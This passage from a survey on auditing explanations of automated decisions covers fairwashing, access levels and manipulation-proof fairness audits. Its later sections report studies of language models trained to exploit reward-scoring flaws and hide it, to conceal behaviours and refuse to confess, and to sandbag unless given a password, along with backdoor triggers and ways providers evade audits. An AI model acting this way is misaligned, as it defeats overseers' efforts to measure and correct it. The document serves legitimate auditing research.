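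Shanklin and colleagues also find that the purpose of a notice doesn't determine how to treat inputs that act together. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. SHAP assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the named reasons would. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

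Tests of how faithful an explanation is to the model don't settle such cases, because different tests can rank the same explanations differently. One test measures how much of the score remains when the model is given only the inputs that the explanation names, and another measures how far the score falls when those inputs are removed. Suppose that a lender's model adds 10 penalty points for a missed payment, a court judgment, or both, and 3 for high debts. An applicant with all three has 13 points. An explanation that names the missed payment does better on the first test, because the missed payment alone adds 10 points while high debts alone add 3. An explanation that names high debts does better on the second test, because removing the debts lowers the score by 3 points, while removing the missed payment leaves it unchanged, since the court judgment still triggers the 10-point penalty.

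### Reporting several explanations together

If no single explanation is correct, the lender could report several. *XALIGN* treats agreement between methods as the most informative case. Comparing methods would have helped against some of the classifiers that Slack and colleagues built. Those designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so a regulator that ran both would have noticed the discrepancy. However, a provider that expected both methods might design a classifier to fool both.

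Thackshanaramana proposes a similar check across models. The lender trains several models that make the same prediction about an applicant and averages the rank correlations between their explanations. When the average from four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed 89% of the time. When the average was below 0.5, it agreed 34% of the time. Thackshanaramana suggests that cases with low averages should go to a human reviewer and that no single explanation should serve as the official reason.

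This would make an honest lender's explanations more reliable, but a lender with something to hide could still leave out any methods or models that spoiled the agreement. Where the explanations disagree, reporting all of them is honest but may not tell the applicant much. For the income-and-area refusal, the applicant would learn only that income and area could each account for anything from none of the gap to all of it. *GRANITE* (2026) tries to reduce such disagreements by dividing the data into regions where interactions or correlations between inputs matter less, so that different methods give similar results.

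A regulator could instead require lenders to use one method and one reference group, which "Fixing the model and the explanation method in advance" examines. Lenders could then no longer choose, but the resulting explanation would still not be the only correct one.

### Inherently interpretable models

Rudin recommends using models that people can read directly. Bordt and colleagues expect that most of their criticism would not apply to such models, though in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested them in an adversarial setting. Thackshanaramana's results offer some indirect support for this expectation. Pairs of linear models gave substantially different explanations in 6.7% of comparisons, compared with 34.4% for pairs of neural networks. But a lender might still be able to search for a linear model that gives a convenient explanation.

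The income-and-area score is itself an interpretable model, yet SHAP produced two opposite explanations of it. Even in a model this simple, there is no fact about which input was to blame. Anyone who sees the formula can do without one, because they can tell that income and area count equally, that the applicant is two points short, and that two more points on either would be enough.

The lender still chooses the inputs and the simple model, and a simple model may predict less well, as it did in the credit data of Blattner and colleagues. The lender must also disclose the model. If it keeps the formula secret and writes only that the applicant's income was too low, the applicant cannot discover that a better postcode would also have been enough.

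## Whether a recipient can check an explanation

A loan applicant who is told she was refused because of low income can check that the lender has her income right and that low income is a plausible reason for refusal, but she can't check whether the lender applies the same rule to everyone else. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare her to somebody turned away from a nightclub. A bouncer who excludes people because of their skin colour will object to their white shoes instead, and someone who is wearing white shoes can't dispute that.

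### Inventing a reason for one refusal

Le Merrer and Trédan divide an application x into the entries that the lender may use, x_l, and the entries that it may not, x_d. They call a model legitimate if changing x_d never changes its decision. A lender with a discriminatory model C can then handle each applicant as follows:

1. Compute the real decision, C(x).
2. Find a legitimate model C′ that gives this applicant the same decision, so that C′(x_l) = C(x).
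3. Explain C′, and send that explanation together with the decision.

A suitable C′ always exists. The crudest one refuses every applicant whose permitted entries are exactly x_l and accepts everyone else. Half of all legitimate models would work, because each model that gives this applicant the wanted answer can be paired with one that reverses all its answers.

An honest lender whose only model was C′ would send the same letter. Any test the applicant applies to the letter therefore gives the same result for both lenders, so no test of a single explanation can expose the dishonest one.

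The crudest C′ would make an odd explanation ("because it is you"), but better ones are easy to produce. If C is a decision tree, the lender can delete each question about a prohibited entry and keep the branch that the applicant would have taken. The lender that requires an income of £45,000 from applicants of one race and £35,000 from everyone else can do this. An applicant of the first race who earns £40,000 would receive a tree with one question, whether her income is at least £45,000. The tree is simple, omits race, and matches the lender's decision for her.

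### Comparing several cases

If her neighbour got a loan on £40,000, the rule in her letter can't be the lender's general rule. Le Merrer and Trédan define an incoherent pair as two applications with the same permitted entries but different decisions. They prove that every discriminatory model has at least one such pair and that legitimate models have none. A single pair therefore proves that a model discriminates, but only by using entries on the prohibited list. A lender that discriminates through postcodes will produce no incoherent pairs if postcode is a permitted entry.

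To test how hard the pairs are to find, they trained 30 neural networks on the German Credit dataset and treated four entries as prohibited: employment, sex and marital status (a single entry), age, and being a foreigner. They then swapped these entries among 50 real applicants. Swapping all four changed 4.25% of decisions, while swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%.

If a fraction p of the pairs is incoherent, an auditor who tests n pairs has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of finding none of the incoherent ones. To get this probability below 1%, the auditor needs 107 pairs when p is 4.25% and about 1,700 when p is 0.27%. Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 and 2,555, but those figures correspond to a 0.1% chance of missing. Heavier discrimination takes fewer pairs to detect. If a lender approved 70% of one group and 55% of otherwise identical applicants from another, and never favoured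 the second group, 15% of pairs would be incoherent and 29 pairs would be enough.

Even 29 pairs are more than one applicant can submit, and a lender can limit or block repeated queries. It can also keep its letters consistent by inventing one C′ for everybody, and then only cases where C′ and the real model disagree would expose it. Researchers call it fairwashing when a provider passes off a fairer model as the explanation of an unfair one. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that such explanations also worked for people outside the group used to build them, and carried over to other models.

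### Whether people notice

Experts might sense that an explanation is misleading even if they can't prove it. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested this on law students who were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. The researchers first asked 47 students which facts about a defendant a bail model should use. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but not earlier jail terms or missed court dates, and wrote three explanations that each matched at least 97% of its decisions.

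In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, chosen at random. They then said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation with none of the four | 70% |
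| An explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani report that the most misleading explanation made trust 9.8 times as likely. That multiple is very imprecise because each group had only about ten students, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Neither a warning that the explanations showed only correlations nor the explanation's close match with the model's decisions prevented this effect. When two inputs always rise and fall together, a rule about one can reproduce every decision based on the other, so an explanation can match a model perfectly and still name the wrong input.

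Later studies mostly had similar results. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) trained a model to predict how people react to feature attributions, then used it to design attributions that would bias their decisions against a particular group. In three of four tasks, people who saw these attributions made less fair decisions, on at least one measure, than people who saw LIME or SHAP. Participants rated the manipulated attributions as no less transparent or useful. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed over 200 participants explanations written by a language model. Participants reported nearly as much trust in wrong answers with persuasive explanations as in correct answers with ordinary ones.

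An accurate explanation can also mislead its recipient. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people the outputs of a model that predicted Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. None of the participants fully worked out this rule. Some also saw accurate but irrelevant material, such as the model's overall accuracy and profiles of similar candidates. Those who saw all of it agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others.

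In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) report studies with 818 non-experts. Explanations that were easier to understand made people notice more bias and trust biased models less. But changing only the design of a display could also make a model seem less biased and raise trust in it, with little effect on how well people understood it. People seem able to spot bias that an explanation makes plain, but a lender that controls the explanation could make the bias harder to see. Readers may also be better at catching bad logic than at noticing missing facts. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied 1,192 people judging headlines and trivia, a somewhat different task. Deceptive explanations persuaded them more than honest ones did, but were less persuasive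 when the conclusion didn't follow from the reasons given.

### Why an auditor might ignore the explanation

Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more students explore the bail model interactively, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. The sample is too small to prove much, but the result fits premise 4 of Bordt and colleagues' argument, that anyone with enough access to check an explanation does not need it.

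Their reasoning starts from the most basic check, whether the explanation has anything to do with the model. To find out, an auditor must submit hypothetical applicants and see the decision and explanation for each. But with that access she can also measure the demographic parity gap on applicants she chooses, or change an applicant's race and see whether the decision changes. Since the lender has no incentive to supply explanations that reveal discrimination, the auditor should ignore them and study the decisions. The search for incoherent pairs, for example, uses only applications and decisions.

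Further access doesn't make the explanations more useful. An auditor with the source code and training data could confirm that the lender had run SHAP properly, but not that it had chosen the correct reference group, since several are defensible. She could also use the same access to test the model more thoroughly.

This argument applies to auditors. An applicant who can't query the model has only the explanation, so it isn't redundant for her, but she can't verify it. Bordt and colleagues also leave open how much an auditor can establish from queries alone, and they take little account of limits on queries. If a lender allows only a few hundred, an explanation that makes each one more informative could be valuable.

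### Explanations that save queries

In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) worked out how far explanations can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. The auditor wants to know whether changing one input alone, such as sex, would alter some of a model's decisions. She knows what type of model the provider uses but not its details. She and the provider agree on an explanation method in advance, and the provider answers each query with a decision and an explanation.

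An auditor without explanations can test random pairs of applications that differ only in sex, but she needs 459 pairs to have a 99% chance of catching a model that treats 1% of such pairs differently. If the model is linear and she receives counterfactual explanations, she needs only one query. In a linear model, the shortest route from a refused application to an approved one changes each input in proportion to its weight. If income has a weight of 3, savings 4 and sex 0, the nearest approved application changes income and savings in the ratio 3 to 4 and leaves sex unchanged. If sex had any weight, the counterfactual would change it too.

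For decision trees, the explanation is the list of questions that led to the decision. In the worst case the number of queries grows with the size of the tree, but the average was much lower. On census income data, one tree took 11 queries with explanations and 248 without. On credit-default data, the largest tree took 54 instead of 905. Anchor explanations can help less. Each one describes a region of applications that would nearly all get the same decision, and in the worst case it saves no queries.

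So Bordt and colleagues go too far if they mean that explanations can add nothing to queries. But these savings depend on the provider being truthful, an assumption Yadav and colleagues state openly. A lender that penalised women could send a counterfactual that changed only income. The auditor could confirm with one query that the higher income leads to approval, but she would also have to show that no application closer to the original would be approved, which is very hard to compute for some types of model.

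Checking an explanation can take more data than the explanation saves. Under the bound that Yadav and colleagues use, an auditor needs about 26,500 samples to confirm an anchor's stated reliability to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, while the test without explanations took 459 pairs. They conclude that an auditor who expects lies should use the test without explanations, as Bordt and colleagues recommend for adversarial settings. Explanations would again reduce the data needed if something else guaranteed the lender's honesty, such as a cryptographic proof that it computed the explanation as stated (see "Fixing the model and the explanation method in advance").

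### Detecting a rigged model

An auditor can also look for signs of deliberate deception. Carmichael and Scheirer designed a detector for the trick that Slack and colleagues built, in which a model behaves innocently only on the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate. The auditor first collects realistic applications and records the model's decisions on them. For any further query, she finds the nearest of these applications and computes

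score = d_other ÷ (d_same + d_other)

where d_same is the typical distance to neighbours that got the same decision as the query, and d_other is the distance to neighbours that got the opposite one. A low score means that the model treated the query unlike similar realistic applications. A rigged model should get many more low scores on artificial cases than on real ones.

Carmichael and Scheirer tried this on three datasets, with five rigged setups and three honest ones for each explanation method. The difference between real and artificial cases separated the rigged models from the honest ones every time. Any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 would have worked for SHAP, but only thresholds between 0.11 and 0.12 would have worked for LIME. An auditor has to choose the threshold without knowing which models are rigged. The method can also discard the suspicious artificial cases and generate more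 realistic ones. On the COMPAS data, this put race back among the leading inputs.

The detector needs realistic data that the lender doesn't control, and enough queries to run LIME or SHAP without arousing suspicion. Carmichael and Scheirer also assume that the lender doesn't know when the audit takes place, and they don't cover lenders that use the trick only occasionally. A lender that merely chose a flattering reference group would pass, because its model behaves the same way throughout.

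### Consistency and truth

Most of these checks compare items the lender supplied, such as a letter with a decision or one letter with another. A contradiction proves that something is false, but a careful lender could give false explanations that are consistent.

Queries can confirm narrower claims. An auditor can test "with £45,000 you would have got the loan" by submitting that application, and an incoherent pair proves that a prohibited entry affects decisions. But these findings apply only to the model that answered the queries. If the lender uses another model for real applicants, more queries won't reveal it. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves a result of this kind and proposes comparing the lender's answers with a second, trusted source of data. Records of loans actually made could be that source. In court, the facts of a case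 sometimes contradict an explanation directly, as "European rights to an explanation of automated decisions" describes.

An auditor can't use queries in the same way to show that a feature attribution is true. They can confirm only that the attribution follows from the lender's model, method and reference group.

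## What each level of model access lets an auditor detect

An auditor who can only send applications to a lender's model and read the decisions doesn't see how the lender built the model, and can only guess what it does with applications she never sent. She could also ask for the probabilities behind the decisions, the model's internal parameters, permission to train it further, or the data and code that produced it. Each request exposes more of the lender's business, so she needs to know what it would let her detect.

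*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into four main kinds. Black-box access lets an auditor query the system and see its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as output probabilities. White-box access covers the model's parameters (weights), its activations (the numbers it computes on its way to an answer) and fine-tuning (further training on new examples). Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documentation and internal test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats this last kind as separate from the other three, so a regulator could hold a lender's training data without being able to query the lender's model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" differently, for access to logs and system settings without any model internals. Its typical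 black-box investigator is an outside regulator called in after an incident.

### Documents and queries

At the lowest level of access, the provider gives the auditor only documents and a selection of outputs. She can check these for contradictions and hold the provider to what it wrote, but she can't tell what it left out. For example, a lender that approved 50 minority applicants and refused thousands could hand over genuine files for only the 50 approvals.

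Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the model, because access to the training data, the training procedure, or the model's "skeleton" (its structure without the parameters) does not establish how the finished model behaves. Each of these can give rise to many different models. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's News Feed algorithm gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. An auditor who read the training procedure could have questioned that number. But the company's data scientists had to look at actual posts to find that those drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation.

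An auditor can also query a model before its release, test it on cases that haven't come up yet, and repeat the same test after the provider redesigns it. The provider doesn't have to disclose its code. Cen and Alur also claim that the results are guaranteed to match the model's behaviour in practice, but this is true only if the provider gives its customers the same model that the auditor tested.

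Casper and colleagues object that there are far too many possible inputs to test. A model might contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. If one application in 10,000 contains the trigger (an invented figure), an auditor who sends 1,000 random applications has a 90% chance of missing it. A developer that knows the test cases can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Queries test the whole system at once, so a chatbot with a good output filter can look safe even if the model behind the filter isn't. An auditor can use queries to show that a failure exists, but can't rule failures out with a finite number of queries without further assumptions.

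The two papers disagree less than this suggests, since Cen and Alur accept that queries are not enough for every audit and reveal nothing about a developer's intentions. How much queries miss depends on what the auditor wants to know. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. In one task, the networks estimated the demographic parity gaps of 1,650 simple classifiers. More queries (up to 100) reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points for all but the smaller networks. Access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points, because an auditor can estimate the gap from the outputs alone.

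### Probabilities, activations and weights

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close a decision was. If changing an applicant's race lowers her estimated chance of repaying from 80% to 65%, and the lender's cut-off is 60%, she gets the loan either way. An auditor who sees only decisions would miss this effect, but one who sees probabilities would find it with a single pair of applications. The lender could still report false probabilities, or answer the auditor using a different model from the one it uses for real applicants.

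In their second task, Goyal and colleagues simulated a dishonest provider. When an auditor submitted an application, the provider sometimes returned the model's response to a similar application that got the opposite decision. The auditing network had to tell these false responses from honest ones. They scored it by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect detection would score 1.

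The network scored about 0.5 when it saw only decisions, however many queries it had. On average, the raw score behind each decision added 0.08, the layer of activations nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it still carried information about which application the model had processed. The total is only about 0.7, but that average includes small query budgets as well as large ones. A provider that fabricated plausible activations would be harder to catch than the simulated one, which handed over genuine activations for the wrong application. An auditor with her own copy of the weights avoids this problem because she can run the model herself, but she still has to establish that customers get the same model.

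White-box access also makes it easier to search for failures. With the weights, an auditor can compute how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use this to choose changes that make a failure more likely instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading language models of 2023, by developing them on open models and then trying them on these closed ones.

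Internal evidence can also support a claim that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If nobody could recover the user's politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence against tailoring than finding no examples of it through queries. Recovering the user's politics would not prove that the chatbot tailors its answers, however, since a model may represent something internally without acting on it.

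Tools that read activations can fail on unfamiliar cases. In their third task, Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on four language models. Detectors trained on the text of 3,000 replies scored 0.90 on average, while those trained on one layer of activations from only 100 replies scored 0.92. But detectors with every layer tested and all 3,000 replies fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on to 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind, in which a model under pressure picks an answer it wouldn't otherwise give, two of the detectors did no better than chance. An auditor who doesn't know what form a provider's deception takes faces the same problem.

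### Data, code and the choice of model

Access to training data and code lets an auditor trace a fault to its source. Casper and colleagues report, for instance, that researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed. An auditor with both the data and the code can also retrain the model and check whether the result matches the model the provider disclosed.

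This is a demanding test, but a provider can cheat and still pass it. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studies how a provider can exploit the fact that many models are about equally accurate but disagree about individuals. Suppose a refused applicant sues a lender. The lender could look for a model that is as accurate as the original, does not use race and also refuses her, and present it in court as the model that decides its loans. The paper distinguishes two ways to get such a model. In hard manipulation, the provider edits a trained model's parameters. In soft manipulation, it trains many models with defensible settings and keeps one that gives the decision it wants.

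Hard manipulation exploits the way most flexible models work. The last step is usually a weighted sum of internal features, which the model then converts into a probability. Take a model with three such features and three applicants:

- Ann has features 1 and 3.
- Ben has features 1 and 2.
- Cal has features 2 and 3.

If the lender adds 5 points to the weights of features 1 and 3 and subtracts 5 from the weight of feature 2, Ann's score rises by 10. Ben's and Cal's scores stay the same, because the two changes affecting each score cancel out.

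Chou and colleagues proved that a provider can do this for anyone in its data if and only if no person's set of features is a weighted combination of other people's. The provider can then move the target's prediction to any value the model can output, affecting only those other people whose internal features are identical to the target's. In practice, the model needs at least as many adjustable parameters as there are distinguishable people in the data.

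They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the predicted event happened and 0 if it didn't. They tested the method on COMPAS, Adult-Income, German Credit and HELOC, a set of about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit. Taking one person at a time, they could reverse the decision for all but one of the roughly 13,000 people in the validation data while keeping the Brier score within 1% of the original model's. They could often move the predicted probability well past the cut-off, too. In HELOC and Adult-Income, they could move it to 0.9 or 0.1, whichever was on the other side of the cut-off, for 99.9% of people. In German Credit they could do so for only 30%, because the validation data has just 200 people and each one therefore has a larger effect on the score.

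Soft manipulation affects fewer people. For each dataset, Chou and colleagues first chose a reference model as an honest analyst might, then trained more than 2,000 alternatives. They counted the people who received the opposite decision from at least one alternative whose Brier score was within 1% of the reference model's. They then repeated the count with stricter requirements for including an alternative. These covered how well it ranks people, whether its probabilities are realistic and, where the data recorded protected groups, whether it spreads favourable decisions much less evenly across those groups than the reference model does.

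| Dataset | Decisions a provider could reverse, Brier score only | With the stricter requirements |
|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| COMPAS | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Adult-Income | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| German Credit | 48.5% | 35.0% |

When they allowed a 5% loss on the Brier score, the figures without the stricter requirements rose to between 18% and 76%.

A provider can manipulate overall estimates in the same way. Chou and colleagues used models of California wildfires to estimate how much of the risk of extreme fire growth is due to climate change, a figure that could determine damages in a lawsuit. Their reference model's estimate was 32%, but they obtained estimates from −11% to 48% by choosing among models of nearly equal accuracy. Stricter requirements narrowed the range to between 1% and 32%, so a defendant could still present an estimate as low as 1%.

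They then worked out which kinds of access would expose each method:

| What the auditor receives | Hard manipulation | Soft manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Missed | Missed |
| Also queries | Missed | Missed |
| Also training data and code | Caught | Missed |
| Also a search plan registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

The table is based on reasoning rather than trials with auditors. It assumes that providers avoid outright lies, which carry penalties, but will describe an edit vaguely as "post-processing". An auditor cannot detect the edit by querying the model, because the edited model answers consistently. An auditor with the data and code can detect it by retraining, which produces the unedited model. The edited file may also look odd. For example, the COMPAS model that Chou and colleagues edited had 24,000 decision trees to handle 2,164 distinguishable groups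 of people.

An auditor who has only the data and code can't detect soft manipulation, because nothing in them is false. When she retrains the model, she gets exactly what the lender said she would. The evidence of manipulation is in the models the lender discarded, and the lender need not have kept any record of them. If the lender had registered a plan before searching for a model, the auditor could detect a model that fell outside that plan (see "Fixing the model and the explanation method in advance"). Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards across ten fields, from insurance to bail, and found no field that requires such a plan.

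An auditor with the data and code can still search for other models that are as accurate as the lender's. If she trains 200 of them and 190 approve the applicant, the refusal depends on an unusual choice that the lender ought to justify. This wouldn't prove bad faith, since an honest lender will sometimes end up with an unusual model by accident.

### Blind auditing games

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden fault and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the first team trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the automatic scoring that developers use during training, and not to reveal this. Three of the four auditing teams found the hidden objective, relying heavily on samples of the training data. The fourth team had no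 training data and could only query the model.

The result is consistent with the case for deeper access, but it comes from only four teams. If access had made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the weights or training data. Because that team lacked both, the game can't show which of them it needed. The game also can't be rerun with the same people once they know the answer.

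To get larger samples, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent in *AuditBench*. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

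The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%. All three were black-box tools, in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. Tools that read or altered activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, but did slightly worse than chat alone on models with tougher training against confession. One tool, which pushed a model's activations towards honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22%, partly because the models then admitted to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

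This is evidence that more access doesn't always produce a better audit. It doesn't show that white-box access is worthless, because an auditor who has it can still send queries, and the agent often misused or ignored its tools. None of the 13 sets included training data or fine-tuning, so the benchmark didn't test the access that the winning teams relied on in the earlier game.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested fine-tuning. A model sandbags when it hides what it can do, for example by deliberately failing a test for dangerous abilities. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, trained two language models to underperform unless a prompt contained a password. They also trained three honest models with distracting quirks, such as a fondness for double negatives. Before any further training, the auditors spent up to 160 person-hours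 studying the models' answers and activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. The sandbaggers were very hard to detect from outside because they imitated the answers of a genuinely weaker model.

The auditors then got up to 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune, and classified two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full abilities of both sandbaggers. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding abilities. Fine-tuning would therefore be more useful to a regulator for finding out what a model can do than for proving that a developer cheated. Taylor and colleagues had only one auditing team, and they warn that models with passwords may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for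 other reasons.

### Trade secrets, security and cost

Providers have real reasons to limit access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that even output probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and structure. Evaluators who can fine-tune a model may learn how to defeat its safeguards, and those who work for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes time from staff who may never have done it before. Dangerous abilities are hardly a concern with a credit model, but a lender can fairly say that its formula is valuable and that applicants who knew it might game it.

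Most of the proposed remedies let auditors use a model's internals without taking them away. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which auditors run their own tests on the provider's servers but can't copy the weights. Auditors could develop those tests on a mock model first. Some harmless-looking requests would let an auditor reconstruct the parameters, so the interface would need careful design, and somebody would have to settle disputes over particular requests. Alternatively, auditors could work in a secure room at the provider's offices, much as more than 300 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, which financial auditors already work under, would cover what the auditors remember. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be the greater risk, since competitors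 regularly try to hire them.

Technical methods could reduce the need for trust on both sides. Charnock and colleagues mention secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer where a test can run without exposing the model or the data, but say these are still too slow and cumbersome for routine use on large models. In the meantime, they would give auditors more access when the stakes are higher. Queries might be enough for a minor update, but auditors would need probabilities and some internal information for a model with a large jump in abilities, and full white-box access for one with an entirely new level of ability.

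Goyal and colleagues propose negotiating all the terms of access together, so that a provider that refuses to open its model would have to allow more queries. This is a good trade for an auditor measuring the demographic parity gap, but a bad one for an auditor trying to catch a provider that swaps its answers, because the network that saw only decisions still did no better than chance after 1,400 queries per model.

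## How far black-box fairness audits can resist manipulation

An auditor who can only query a lender's model can still measure its demographic parity gap, and she might estimate it at about two percentage points from a few hundred answers. The lender can make that estimate misleading by answering every query truthfully and, after the audit, replacing the model with one that treats people her queries didn't cover differently. It can also send her answers that real applicants wouldn't get, which makes the audit wrong from the start. These two kinds of manipulation mostly require different defences.

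### Switching models after the audit

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, describe a later switch as a game:

1. The auditor knows what type of model the lender uses (decision trees, say), but not which particular model.
2. She submits applications, and the lender answers truthfully with its current model.
3. The lender may then deploy any other model of the same type, provided that it repeats the answers given in the audit.

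The lender has to repeat its answers because the auditor could easily resubmit the same applications and notice a change.

Let H be the set of models the lender could use, h the audited model, and S the applications in the audit. The consistent models are those that agree with h on all of S:

H(h, S) = { h′ in H : h′(x) = h(x) for every x in S }

The auditor wants to know the diameter, which is the largest possible difference between the gaps of two consistent models. Here the gap is positive when group A does better and negative when group B does, so it ranges from −1 to 1 and the diameter can be as large as 2.

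An audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if its estimate is within ε of the fairness gap of every model consistent with the answers the auditor received. If the largest and smallest of these possible gaps differ by at most 2ε, the auditor can achieve this by reporting their midpoint.

Random sampling can give an accurate estimate that isn't manipulation-proof. In an example adapted from Yan and Zhang, group A has 200 applicants, and the lender refuses everyone in group B whichever model it uses. The auditor submits 100 randomly chosen applications from group A, sees 60 approvals and estimates the gap in approval rates at 60 percentage points, which is probably close to the truth. Afterwards the lender can keep those 100 decisions the same and decide the other 100 however it likes. The gap falls to 30 points if it refuses them all and rises to 80 if it approves them all.

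The auditor can do much better if she knows the model is simple. Suppose the lender approves everyone above some income, and 1,000 applicants all have different incomes. She asks about the applicant with the middle income, then about the middle applicant in whichever half contains the cut-off, and so on. After ten questions she knows where the cut-off falls among the applicants, and any two single-cut-off models that fit the answers make the same decision on each of the 1,000 applicants.

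Yan and Zhang extend this idea to other types of model. Their algorithm picks the question that leaves the fewest further questions if the lender's answers are as unhelpful as possible, and stops once the diameter is at most 2ε. No deterministic method needs fewer questions in the worst case, but finding the best question takes an impractical amount of computing. Their faster, randomised algorithm still has to train many models of the lender's type, and they tried it only on linear models with small datasets.

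### Models that can fit any answers

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that clever questions don't help if the lender's type of model can fit any set of answers. An answer about one applicant then reveals nothing about how a later model will treat anyone else, and the diameter depends only on how much of each group the auditor has covered:

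diameter = 2 − (share of group A audited + share of group B audited)

If the auditor checks 50 of the 500 people in each group, the diameter is 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8. The lender could approve the remaining 90% of group A and refuse the remaining 90% of group B, or do the reverse, and the gaps of those two models differ by 1.8. The diameter is the same whichever 50 people she picks from each group, so choosing them at random works as well as any other method.

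She can still choose how many people to audit from each group. If one group has 100 people and the other has 900, auditing all of the smaller group gives a diameter of 1, while auditing 10 people from the smaller group and 90 from the larger gives 1.8. But with the first plan, she would learn nothing about how the lender treats the larger group.

An auditor who doesn't know the type of model is in the same position, because she can't rule out any set of answers. Günther and colleagues found that explanations are also uninformative without some knowledge of the model.

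Real models can't fit every possible set of answers, but some come close. Large models can memorise arbitrary answers for their training cases and still predict well for other people. Godinot and colleagues point out that a company with such a model doesn't have to lie, because it can train the model to give acceptable answers on the audited cases and pursue any other aim elsewhere.

They tested how flexible ordinary models are, using linear models, perceptrons (a basic kind of neural network), decision trees and boosted trees with a wide range of settings. They used the COMPAS and Adult-Income datasets and the records of 395 school students, and each audit covered a random 10% of a dataset. They measured a model type's capacity by how well it could fit random labels, and its manipulability by the average diameter after an audit.

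Manipulability rose with model capacity. It reached almost 2 on Adult-Income and the student records, where the tree-based models could fit almost anything. On the two larger datasets, linear models and perceptrons had very low manipulability whatever their settings.

An honest lender would normally choose the settings that predict best for new people. On COMPAS and Adult-Income, those settings gave a diameter close to zero, so a random sample was enough. But a dishonest lender could choose the most manipulable settings, usually losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions were decision trees and linear models on the student records. The auditor is therefore safe only if the lender chooses a model that is easy to audit or a regulator requires one. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than black-box access.

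### How much room a limited audit leaves

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how far a company could widen an existing gap after an audit of B cases. Call the group with the higher approval rate the favoured group. A lender that wanted to widen the gap would approve people in the favoured group whom it had refused, and refuse people in the other group whom it had approved. Let N be the number of people in these two categories, and s_max the size of the larger group. The lender can then increase the gap by at least

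(N − B) ÷ s_max

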